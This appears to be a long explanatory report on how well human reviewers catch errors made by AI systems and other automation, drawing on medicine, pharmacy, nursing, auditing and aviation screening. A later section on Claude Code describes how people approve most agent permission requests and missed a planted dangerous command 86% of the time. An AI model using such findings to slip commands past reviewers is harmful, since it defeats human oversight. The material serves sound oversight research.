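In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that the errors were clinically significant and that about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

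Physicians with the flawed advice scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. These averages hide part of the damage because half of the advice in the flawed group was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, and those cases were no easier than the rest, accuracy on the three with errors was about

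$$2 \times 76.1\% - 90.5\% \approx 62\%$$

That would mean a wrong diagnosis in 38% of the cases with wrong advice, roughly four times the rate in the other group.

The trial compares wrong advice with right advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. But the course did not make the physicians immune to automation bias, which matters because the AI Act requires that overseers be made aware of that bias.

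A follow-up trial suggests that people do better when something points them to the doubtful cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light based on the average of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be very small, and the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light would also do little to reveal a mistake that all three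 models shared with ChatGPT.

#### Earlier experiments

The results were worse in a mammography experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

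The result differs from the heart-sound trial's partly because radiologists choose among several categories of suspicion. When the system's suggestion is wrong, they are less likely to pick the right answer by chance than people choosing between two. The radiologists had also just seen the system get ten in a row right. Neither trial used a real AI's errors, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about any product on sale.

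*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were mostly in decision tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The first block of the heart-sound trial fits this pattern. But overall accuracy doesn't give a miss probability, because a person who catches many of the AI's errors may still bring the team's score below the AI's by overturning correct answers.

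The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before most doctors had a language model to consult. In newer trials, trained physicians also followed fluent wrong advice when using the tool was optional. The losses were smaller than in the mammography study, but the tasks differ too much to tell whether reviewers have improved.

### Errors that a single case doesn't reveal

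Discrimination is harder to see than the AI's wrong answers about particular patients in the medical trials, because each decision may look reasonable on its own. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made decisions with help from an AI. In some cases the AI's recommendations were discriminatory, and in others the researchers had programmed it to be fair. Gaudeul and colleagues report in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) that participants were equally likely to follow either AI, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased, but the participants' own prejudices still affected them.

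Some participants said in later interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override an AI. So a reviewer may leave an error uncorrected because nobody has made clear that it counts as one. The experiment can't show how the same people would behave over months in their own jobs, with real applicants who might complain.

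Better guidance would not help a reviewer catch errors that show up only across many decisions. Suppose a bank's AI recommends loans for 60% of men and 50% of equally creditworthy women. An employee who reviews ten applications from each group would expect to see six approvals for men and five for women, but could easily see the reverse by chance. Only someone who compares hundreds of decisions could detect the difference reliably. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system. An assessor should not count case-by-case review as a control against this kind of harm without direct evidence that it works.

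### When errors are rare

In the invented pharmacy, one order in 1,000 is dangerous. That rarity matters because people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

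Part of the explanation is that people stop looking sooner. If nearly every image is empty, a quick "no" is nearly always right, so people learn to answer quickly. They also come to need stronger evidence before they say "yes". Signal detection theory, the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty, shows that this can be sensible. If a fraction $p$ of the orders is dangerous, a pharmacist who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes should reject an order when

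$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{safe})} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false rejection}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

If half of the orders are dangerous and both mistakes are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1. If only one order in 1,000 is dangerous, the right-hand side is 999, so a pharmacist who tries to be right as often as possible should approve an order even when the evidence points fairly strongly to an error. But a missed overdose is much worse than an unnecessary phone call to the doctor. If it is 999 times worse, the right-hand side is 1 again, and the pharmacist has no reason to be less suspicious just because errors are rare. However, people seem to adapt to how often errors occur without adjusting enough for how bad they are.

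The effect also seems to occur in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The comparison isn't perfect, because a special session differs from a working day in other ways, such as interruptions.

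Not every study finds the effect. In 2003, David Gur and colleagues varied the share of abnormal chest images from 2% to 28% and found no significant difference in how well readers told normal from abnormal. But this measure doesn't capture readers' threshold for reporting an abnormality, which seems to shift most. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty clicks. Wolfe's group later replied that with more difficult images, people missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

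The 30% miss rate doesn't transfer directly to the pharmacy, because reading a dose on a screen is different from searching a cluttered picture, and dangerous orders are ten times rarer than the rarest tools. But the experiments do show that a test with many errors can give a misleading miss probability. Based on how often Wolfe's volunteers missed tools when half of the images contained one, they would be expected to miss 0.7 tools in 1,000 images when only ten contained one, but they missed three.

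### Supervising a car that rarely fails

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Beth Osyk apply similar reasoning to the drivers who supervise automated cars during road tests. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), they multiply the rate at which the automation fails by the probability that the supervisor doesn't handle a failure. As the car improves, the automation fails less often, but the supervisor has less to do and becomes less likely to react in time. They therefore think a more mature system can be harder to supervise safely.

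Improving an automated system lets more mistakes through only if the overseer's probability of missing a mistake rises by a larger factor than the number of mistakes falls. In an invented example, a test car makes 100 dangerous mistakes a month and its driver misses 1% of them, so one a month gets through. If the developers cut the mistakes to ten but the driver grows bored and misses 20%, two a month get through, and the improved car is more dangerous. In Wolfe's experiment, tools became 50 times rarer and the miss probability rose only about fourfold, so the total number of misses still fell sharply. A net increase is more plausible for a driver, who may sit for hours with nothing to do and then have a second or two to act, than for a pharmacist who can take time over a suspicious order.

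In March 2018 an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and did not predict her path correctly. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, so it began to slow the car and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

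The driver was supposed to cover for such failures. She had been looking at her phone during the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In the terms the NRC uses for nuclear plants, the intervention was feasible but not reliable.

Uber had done a lot to make the driver's oversight unreliable. It had stopped putting a second employee in the car a few months earlier. A camera recorded the driver, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while the automated system was driving, which left the driver as almost the only protection. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and lack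 of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

One crash is a reason not to assume that a person will stay alert because the job requires it, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how often people miss errors.

### Where review did catch errors

In some settings, people catch most of a machine's errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these are the shares of notes with at least one such error, about one faulty note in eight stayed faulty, a miss probability of 0.12. The conditions were unusually good because most notes contained a serious error, so nobody could fall into the habit of approving everything, and a clinician who has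 just seen the patient knows what the note should say. Checking also takes time; in simulations of similar tools, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a note. The review warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong.

The experiment closest to the invented pharmacy also had fairly good results. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, had 30 American pharmacists compare a photograph of a filled medicine bottle with a reference image and accept or reject it. Each did 100 comparisons alone and 100 with an AI's advice. In the set with advice, 24 bottles held the wrong drug. The AI flagged 22 of these and approved the other two. Half the pharmacists saw only whether the pills matched in features such as colour and shape, and the other half also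 saw how certain the AI was.

Without AI, the pharmacists rejected 81% of the misfilled bottles. When the AI wrongly approved one, they still rejected 77% if they saw only the matches and 83% if they also saw the AI's certainty. Wrong advice therefore did little harm, unlike in the mammography study. The difference between 77% and 83% means almost nothing, because each group's figure comes from only 30 decisions (15 pharmacists with two such bottles each), of which 23 and 25 were correct rejections.

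The pharmacists also accepted some bottles that the AI had correctly flagged. The group that saw only the matches accepted 8% of these, or about 1.8 of 22, and caught about 1.5 of the two misfilled bottles that the AI had missed. Together, pharmacist and AI caught about 21.7 of the 24 misfilled bottles, slightly fewer than the 22 the AI would have caught alone. These pharmacists helped mainly by overruling false alarms, accepting 81% of the 16 good bottles that the AI had wrongly flagged. With the certainty display, pharmacist and AI caught about 22.8 of the misfilled bottles, slightly more than the AI alone.

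About a quarter of the bottles in the experiment were wrong, compared with the 1.5% dispensing error rate the researchers cite for practice. They also lowered the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough of its mistakes. The session lasted about an hour, with no telephone or queue of customers.

A later experiment by the same group shows why an AI's real errors may be hard to catch. Kim and colleagues found that in 93% of its wrong identifications, the AI had confused drugs of the same colour and shape. Pharmacists are also most likely to confuse drugs that look alike, so the software and the pharmacist can both misidentify the same bottle even with no link between them.

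Explanations may help people catch a machine's errors, but the evidence conflicts. In the radiology experiment *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians were better at finding and correcting a language model's errors when it explained its reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more. An explanation is probably most useful if the reader can check its steps. For example, a radiologist can check "the shadow in the lower left lung suggests pneumonia" against the image, but "appropriate for the patient's weight" doesn't give a pharmacist any steps to check.

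### What separates good detection from poor

The table expresses each result as the share of errors that people missed. The mammography row includes all incorrect ratings, some of which may not have matched the AI's wrong suggestion.

| What people checked | How common the errors or targets were | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition notes (*For the record*) | Nearly two in three notes | About 12% |
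| Medicine bottles, without AI (Lester and colleagues) | About one in four | 19% |
| Medicine bottles that the AI wrongly approved (Lester and colleagues) | Two in 100 | 17% to 23% |
| Heart sounds, last block (Schlicker and colleagues) | Every recommendation | 42% |
| Mammograms with a wrong suggestion (Dratsch and colleagues) | 12 in 40 | 54% to 80% |
| Cancers in routine screening (Evans and colleagues) | Rare | 30% |

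The ease of checking seems to explain much of the variation. A pharmacist can compare two pictures of pills, and a clinician can compare a note with a conversation they remember. A reviewer assessing a heart murmur or a faint shadow has nothing similar to compare it with, so they have only their own judgement, which the machine's answer can sway. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites supporting research in which people deferred to an AI more as its output became harder to verify. Gaube and colleagues likewise say that successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work.

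Expertise helps, as the mammography study showed, but an expert who believes the machine is better may defer to it. An assessor should ask what the organisation has told reviewers about the system's accuracy. A 96% accuracy figure from validation may be true and still lead reviewers to accept wrong outputs when the system fails. The assessor should also ask how often reviewers find errors. If they go weeks without seeing one, they will probably catch a smaller share of errors than participants did in an experiment where a quarter of the items were wrong.

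An assessor with no local data could reasonably start with a miss probability of 0.2 for a direct comparison with reliable information on the same screen, and 0.5 or more for a judgement that the reviewer can't easily check. Both should be higher if errors are rare and nothing marks the suspicious cases. These starting points are a judgement based on a few small experiments, mostly in medicine. They are higher than the 0.1 probability of failure that process engineers commonly assume for a response to an alarm.

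They would also change the decision at the invented hospital. With a dose limit whose PFD is 0.05, six dangerous orders a year get past the cabinet if the pharmacist catches nothing, and the hospital will accept one. If the pharmacist missed 19% of them, as the pharmacists who checked bottles without AI did, about 1.1 a year would reach patients, slightly more than the hospital accepts. About one in four of the bottles those pharmacists checked was wrong.

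## When a second reviewer adds protection

A second reviewer adds less protection if they tend to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose that two pharmacists in the invented hospital each miss 10% of dangerous orders. If the second also misses 10% of the orders that got past the first, the pair misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and one dangerous order reaches a patient every ten months instead of every month. But the second pharmacist is likely to miss more than 10% of those orders, because they are probably harder to spot than the rest. The two pharmacists also have similar training and use the same screen, and the second may know that a colleague has already approved the orders.

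Two pharmacists can miss the same orders even if they never speak to each other. Suppose half of the errors are obvious and half are subtle, and each pharmacist misses 2% of the obvious ones and 18% of the subtle ones. Each still misses 10% overall, but together they miss (0.02² + 0.18²)/2, or about 1.6%. In general, if each error is as hard for one pharmacist as for the other and nothing else links them, the share that both miss is

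$$\text{joint miss probability} = (\text{average miss probability})^2 + \text{variance of the miss probability across errors}$$

The pair therefore gets down to 1% only if all errors are equally hard to spot.

### The dependence formulas

The THERP handbook from Sandia National Laboratories gives formulas for the probability that a second person misses an error that the first has already missed. The formulas use N, the probability that the second person would miss the error if the first person's failure had no influence. An analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence by judging how close the two tasks are in function, place and time, and each level has its own formula. The table applies the formulas to two pharmacists who each have a miss probability of 0.1 and face ten dangerous orders a month.

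| Dependence | Second person's miss probability after the first has missed | With N = 0.1 | Both miss | Dangerous orders reaching patients each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 | 0.145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 0.0229 | 0.229 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Under moderate dependence, the second pharmacist repeats the first one's failure one time in seven and misses with their usual probability N the other six times. So even a second pharmacist who would never miss an order alone can cut missed orders by a factor of at most 20 under low dependence, 7 under moderate and 2 under high. If dependence is high, training the second pharmacist barely helps, because cutting N from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers their miss probability only from 0.55 to 0.505.

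The levels themselves are guesses. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. They estimated dependence from the mistakes of students operating a simulated nuclear plant. In eight example pairs of actions, the weight on repeating the earlier failure ranged from 20% to 100%, compared with THERP's 5% for low dependence and 50% for high. These examples may overstate the problem, because each comes from only 12 to 16 trials and includes at least one student who failed at both actions. They also concern one person performing two actions, not two people checking the same thing.

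The handbook has separate figures for people who check someone else's work. A checker on a routine task misses an error with probability 0.1 when using written materials and 0.2 without them. The probability is 0.01 if the check involves something active, such as taking a measurement. A second checker on a routine task misses an error with probability 0.5, and the handbook does not count a third checker as added protection. A first pharmacist at 0.1 and a second at 0.5 would let through one dangerous order every two months, which is close to the result for high dependence.

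A well-chosen second reviewer can also catch more of the first reviewer's misses than an independent one would. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) contrasts positive dependence, where one error makes another more likely, with negative dependence, where an error can make a later success more likely. The pharmacist misses a tenth of the six arithmetic errors each month and all four of the wrong weights, so 4.6 wrong orders get through. A second pharmacist doing the same check would reduce that only to 4.06. A nurse who weighs each child would catch nine in ten of the wrong weights, but none of the arithmetic errors. Alone she would let 6.4 wrong orders through, more than the pharmacist does, but together they would let through only one.

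### Combining barriers in Omega 20

INERIS's Omega 20 has simpler rules. The analyst may add up the confidence levels of several human barriers in a scenario if they have no common failure mode. Two barriers at level 1, each reducing risk by a factor of 10, together reach level 2, a factor of 100. If both serve the same safety function and rely on the same person or equipment, the analyst may count only the one with the lower level. On a strict reading, if two pharmacists' rejections work through the same cabinet lock, the analyst could count only one review.

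When the second barrier starts only after the first has failed, the analyst adds their response times. In the hypothetical example, the nurse who checks for signs of an overdose can take up to 90 minutes to respond. If a ward doctor then needs 60 minutes to find and treat what she missed, the total can reach 150 minutes. That is too long for a drug that does lasting damage after two hours, although the doctor's 60 minutes alone would be fast enough.

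INERIS makes an exception when the same person checks conditions before a hazardous activity starts and responds if something goes wrong later. The analyst may add the levels of the two barriers because the tasks are quite distinct, provided that the barriers share no other failure mode. A pharmacist who wrongly believes that 50 mg per kilogram is a normal dose would not meet that condition, because the same belief can defeat both barriers.

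The method is more cautious about repeating a check before an activity starts. In its example, a production operator measures the acidity of a mixture and the company's laboratory measures it again before the reaction. The second check can raise the confidence level by at most one, up to a maximum of 3, because operators who trust each other may come to informal arrangements. This limit reduces the total for two level 2 checks from 4 to 3, but two level 1 checks still reach level 2, which gives a credit of 100. For two reviewers who each miss 5% of errors, that credit is about right under THERP's moderate dependence, where the pair misses 0.9% of errors. Under high dependence the pair misses 2.6%, and the factor is only about 38.

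### What happened when nurses checked each other

Nurses have checked each other's work for decades, so there is some evidence from hospitals. In 2016, researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medication at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check most doses independently, without the first nurse telling them what to expect. Of the 3,563 doses that required such a check, only 36 got one. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared details such as the drug's name, which can lead the second nurse to see what they expect to see.

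The researchers found errors at almost the same rate with a double-check (72 per 100 doses) as without a complete one (71 per 100). These rates are high because they include departures from preparation instructions and hospital policy as well as wrong drugs and doses. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is possible. The study can't show whether independent checks work, because the nurses hardly did any. The double-checks took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes.

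Double-checking looked more effective when the policy made it optional. Nurses double-checked about a quarter of those doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for the ones they checked. This may be because a nurse who asks for help when something seems odd directs a colleague to a doubtful dose. But nurses who asked may also have been taking more care with that dose.

In a more recent simulation of checks that really were separate, researchers gave 82 nurses from two children's hospitals sets of medication orders containing planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs caught 77.7%. If the nurses in a pair had each missed 33.7% of the errors independently, the pair would have missed about 11% (0.337²). Pairs actually missed 22.3%, almost exactly the 22.5% that THERP's formula gives for high dependence.

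Part of that gap came from social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when sharing a task. Early-career nurses caught more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair. Working in pairs brought them no clear benefit, while experienced nurses caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs.

An older comparison suggests a similarly small gain. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a rate of 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single checking. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the second nurse caught about 29% of the errors that the first missed. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

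Second checks can also fail completely in an emergency. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes simulations in which nurses had a chance to catch 29 errors at the double-check, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together and did not recognise the error, so a more complete checklist could have helped with at most the other 15.

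*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that double-checking prevents more errors than single checking. Records of double-checks can't show whether it does, because a documented check is not necessarily independent or attentive, according to another systematic review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*. Two signatures on a chart therefore have the same weakness as the approval log in the invented pharmacy.

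Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* reports that after mandatory double-checks for high-risk medications were removed, researchers followed 4,417 children over 40 months and saw no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths in hospital. The article argues against mandatory double-checking, and other improvements over the same period could have hidden a loss of protection. Still, the result gives hospitals a reason to test the rule before assuming it protects patients.

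### Two reviewers and one AI

A second reviewer who doesn't know what the first decided may still be influenced by the AI's output. If both pharmacists read "appropriate for the patient's weight" before they look at the dose, the same sentence can reassure both. Hiding the AI's answer until each reviewer has given their own would keep it from influencing their initial answers, but not the final decision. This approach did not help in the heart-sound trial.

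Two reviewers who rely only on the same summary will both miss any error that can't be detected from it. Suppose that in two of the ten dangerous orders each month, the AI's summary leaves out the fact that makes the order dangerous, such as kidney disease that calls for a lower dose. Nobody who reads only the summary can find those two. One reviewer who misses a tenth of the other eight lets 2.8 orders through, and two such reviewers working independently let 2.08 through. Adding more reviewers who read only the summary can't bring the total below two. The EU's two-person rule for face matches can have the same weakness.

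Reviewers may also ask an AI to help them check a draft. If both use the model that wrote it, the model can repeat the same error to each of them, and each may mistake the answer for an independent second opinion. Using a different company's model should help if the two models make different mistakes, but they may share some because developers may train their models on much of the same text.

Two reviewers can catch fewer errors than one if each relies on the other. A pharmacist who knows a colleague will check every order may skim, and the colleague may skim orders the first pharmacist has already approved. Suppose a pharmacist working alone misses 10% of dangerous orders. If each pharmacist misses more than about 32% (√0.1) when they share the job, the pair will miss more than 10%, even if their failures are otherwise independent.

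### What would show that dependence is low

Low dependence is more plausible when the second reviewer reaches an answer before seeing the first reviewer's or the AI's, and gets the critical facts from a different source, such as a fresh weighing. Nakata, in *Improving Human Reliability On Checking*, recommends asking checkers to report a value they can't guess instead of answering yes or no. A pharmacist who has to calculate the dose and type it in can't simply agree with the draft. Some mistakes will still recur. Nakata cites a finding that 10% to 15% of errors in typed data remain when people enter the data twice to catch them.

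To measure dependence, an organisation needs a set of errors that it already knows about, and both reviewers must check them separately. Agreement between the reviewers on ordinary work is no substitute, because two people who approve everything always agree. Yang and Park derive a formula for the degree of dependence, which as a fraction is

$$a = \frac{m - wN}{w(1 - N)}$$

Here *w* is the number of errors that the first reviewer missed, *m* is the number that both missed, and N is again the second reviewer's own miss probability. An *a* of 0 means independence and 1 means complete dependence. THERP's low, moderate and high levels correspond to 0.05, 0.14 and 0.5. Suppose two pharmacists each check the same 200 known errors and each miss 20, so N is 0.1. If eight of the errors they missed are the same, *a* = (8 − 2)/(20 × 0.9) = 0.33, which is between moderate and high.

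Showing that dependence is low takes a lot of data. If both pharmacists had missed only two of the same orders, as independence would predict, the 95% confidence interval for the second pharmacist's miss probability on those 20 orders would run from about 1% to 32%. That range includes the 23% that THERP gives for moderate dependence. To rule out moderate dependence, the hospital might need around 100 misses by the first pharmacist, which would require about 1,000 known errors. The AI takes more than eight years to produce that many dangerous drafts.

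Without such data, an assessor could reasonably assume high dependence, as in the simulation with nurses. Even then, a second reviewer may be worth having. In the invented hospital, six dangerous orders a year get past the less reliable dose limit, and the target is to let through no more than one. A single pharmacist who missed 19% of the six would let through about 1.1, narrowly failing the target. Two such pharmacists with high dependence would let through about 0.7, and they would still meet the target if each missed as many as 26%.

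## Measuring a review that is in use

The 19% miss rate in the last calculation came from other pharmacists checking pill bottles in an experiment. Once the invented hospital is running its own review, it can measure that review's miss rate directly. Financial auditors have long had a similar job. Companies rely on managers to review figures for mistakes, and auditors have to decide whether those reviews work.

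### How auditors test a review

Auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation. The design is effective if the control would prevent or detect serious errors when competent people with enough authority carry it out as intended. The operation is effective if they do carry it out that way. The screens in Omega 20 mostly test design. A control with an effective design may still fail in operation, for example if a pharmacist with a good screen and plenty of time approves orders unread.

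The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Its staff issued *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) because inspectors kept finding audits that relied on controls without enough evidence. In 46 of 309 audits in the 2010 inspections, auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion on the company's controls, and in 39 of those 46 they also lacked enough for their opinion on the accounts. Auditors who trust a control often check the accounts less thoroughly, just as a chemical site that counts a useless human check as a safeguard buys weaker equipment.

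The staff advise that confirming someone signed off a review "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. The auditor has to find out what the reviewer did to identify and investigate anything unusual, and whether anyone corrected any errors that were found.

A review must also be precise enough to pick up errors that matter. Comparing revenue for each product line is usually more precise than comparing the company's total, and a low threshold for investigating differences is more precise than a high one. It also helps if the reviewer can predict what the figure should be and aims to find errors rather than just explain differences. In the pharmacy, someone who checks each ward's total drug use once a week would be unlikely to notice a single tenfold dose, but someone who compares every dose with the permitted one could.

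The PCAOB also wants auditors to test the information that the reviewer relies on, including the database queries behind a report. If the hospital's drug list gives a limit that is ten times too high, even a careful pharmacist will approve an overdose. So the hospital needs to check both the pharmacists and a sample of the weights and limits they see on the screen.

In one of the PCAOB's examples, a company has four branches, and each branch's financial controller compares monthly expenses with the previous year and the forecast, and investigates large differences. The auditor takes the same information for selected months, repeats the analysis and compares the results with the controller's. An auditor may not skip this work just because the accounts had no errors. Similarly, a month without overdoses in the pharmacy may mean only that the AI made few mistakes.

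Some auditors still test reviews poorly. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) describes teams that never looked at how a reviewer had judged whether forecasts were reasonable, and one that ignored gaps in the reviewer's information. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) reports serious deficiencies in eight of the 64 KPMG audits that inspectors examined. In four of the eight, KPMG had not sufficiently tested the design or operation of controls. Inspectors mostly pick risky audits, so these figures don't describe the firm's work as a whole.

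### Approvals, overrides and review times

The easiest figures to collect are those that software already logs. In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, an AI agent writes and runs code and can ask the user's permission before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%.

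Anthropic suspects that many users click "approve" by reflex. That may well be true, but it can't be inferred from the 97% approval rate for commands. If 3% of the commands were harmful and users rejected exactly those, the approval rate would also be 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to reject some things, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

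Override rates also don't measure how often a reviewer misses dangerous cases. Suppose two pharmacists each review 10,000 orders in a month, 10 of them dangerous, and reject 100. One picks the 100 at random and stops an average of 0.1 dangerous orders. The other stops nine dangerous orders and 91 safe ones. Both have an override rate of 1%, but the first has a miss probability of 0.99 and the second has a miss probability of 0.1.

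Short review times can show that a check isn't happening. If recalculating a dose takes 90 seconds and the log shows that most approvals take ten seconds, the pharmacists aren't recalculating most doses. But long review times are weak evidence of checking, because an order may sit open on the screen while the pharmacist is on the phone.

Logs can also show how many items skip the review. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode with no permission prompts. If a quarter of the dangerous commands never reached a person, and people missed half of the rest, the overall miss probability would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.63.

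### Seeded errors

Measuring how often reviewers miss dangerous items requires knowing which items are dangerous. The most direct way is to plant known errors, called seeded errors, among the real work and count how many the reviewers catch.

Airports have tested baggage screeners during normal work for more than two decades. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was fictional if they raised the alarm, or that they missed it if they let the bag through. The airport gets a detection rate under normal working conditions, including queues and tired staff.

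In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined how well these results measure individual screeners. They recommended pooling results over time, because each screener sees too few fictional threats for a reliable figure. They also recommended using a large, representative library of threats and taking into account that objects are harder to recognise from an odd angle or in a cluttered bag.

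Projected images test only whether screeners can read an X-ray. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock weapons and explosives through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case an alarm went off, but the officer who searched the tester missed a fake explosive taped to his back. Because the steps after detection can also fail, the invented hospital should keep tracking a seeded order after the pharmacist's click and check that the dispensing cabinet stays locked.

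#### A seeded test of people supervising an AI agent

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, so the miss probability was 0.86. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

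Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check, which blocked 937 and let 116 through. People had stopped six of those 116, so using both checks together would have reduced the number of misses to 110. People caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 13.6% overall, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files were at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether a few careful people catch nearly all such commands or everyone catches one occasionally. An organisation testing its own reviewers should give each of them several seeds.

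Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may be more careful with those changes, but the experiment didn't test that.

### How many seeds are enough

Suppose the invented hospital seeds 60 errors and its pharmacists catch 54. The measured miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. With ten dangerous drafts a month, between 0.4 and 2.1 a month would reach patients. The result is compatible with a risk reduction factor anywhere from about 5 to 25.

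The hospital needs a different calculation to support a claim that the miss rate is at most 10%. A pharmacist who misses exactly 10% of errors catches *n* in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. This falls below 5% when

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} \approx 28.4$$

So catching 29 out of 29 seeded errors supports the claim with 95% confidence. The table shows how many seeded errors the hospital needs if it allows some misses.

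| Misses in the test | To support a miss rate of at most 20% | At most 10% | At most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 seeds | 29 seeds | 299 seeds |
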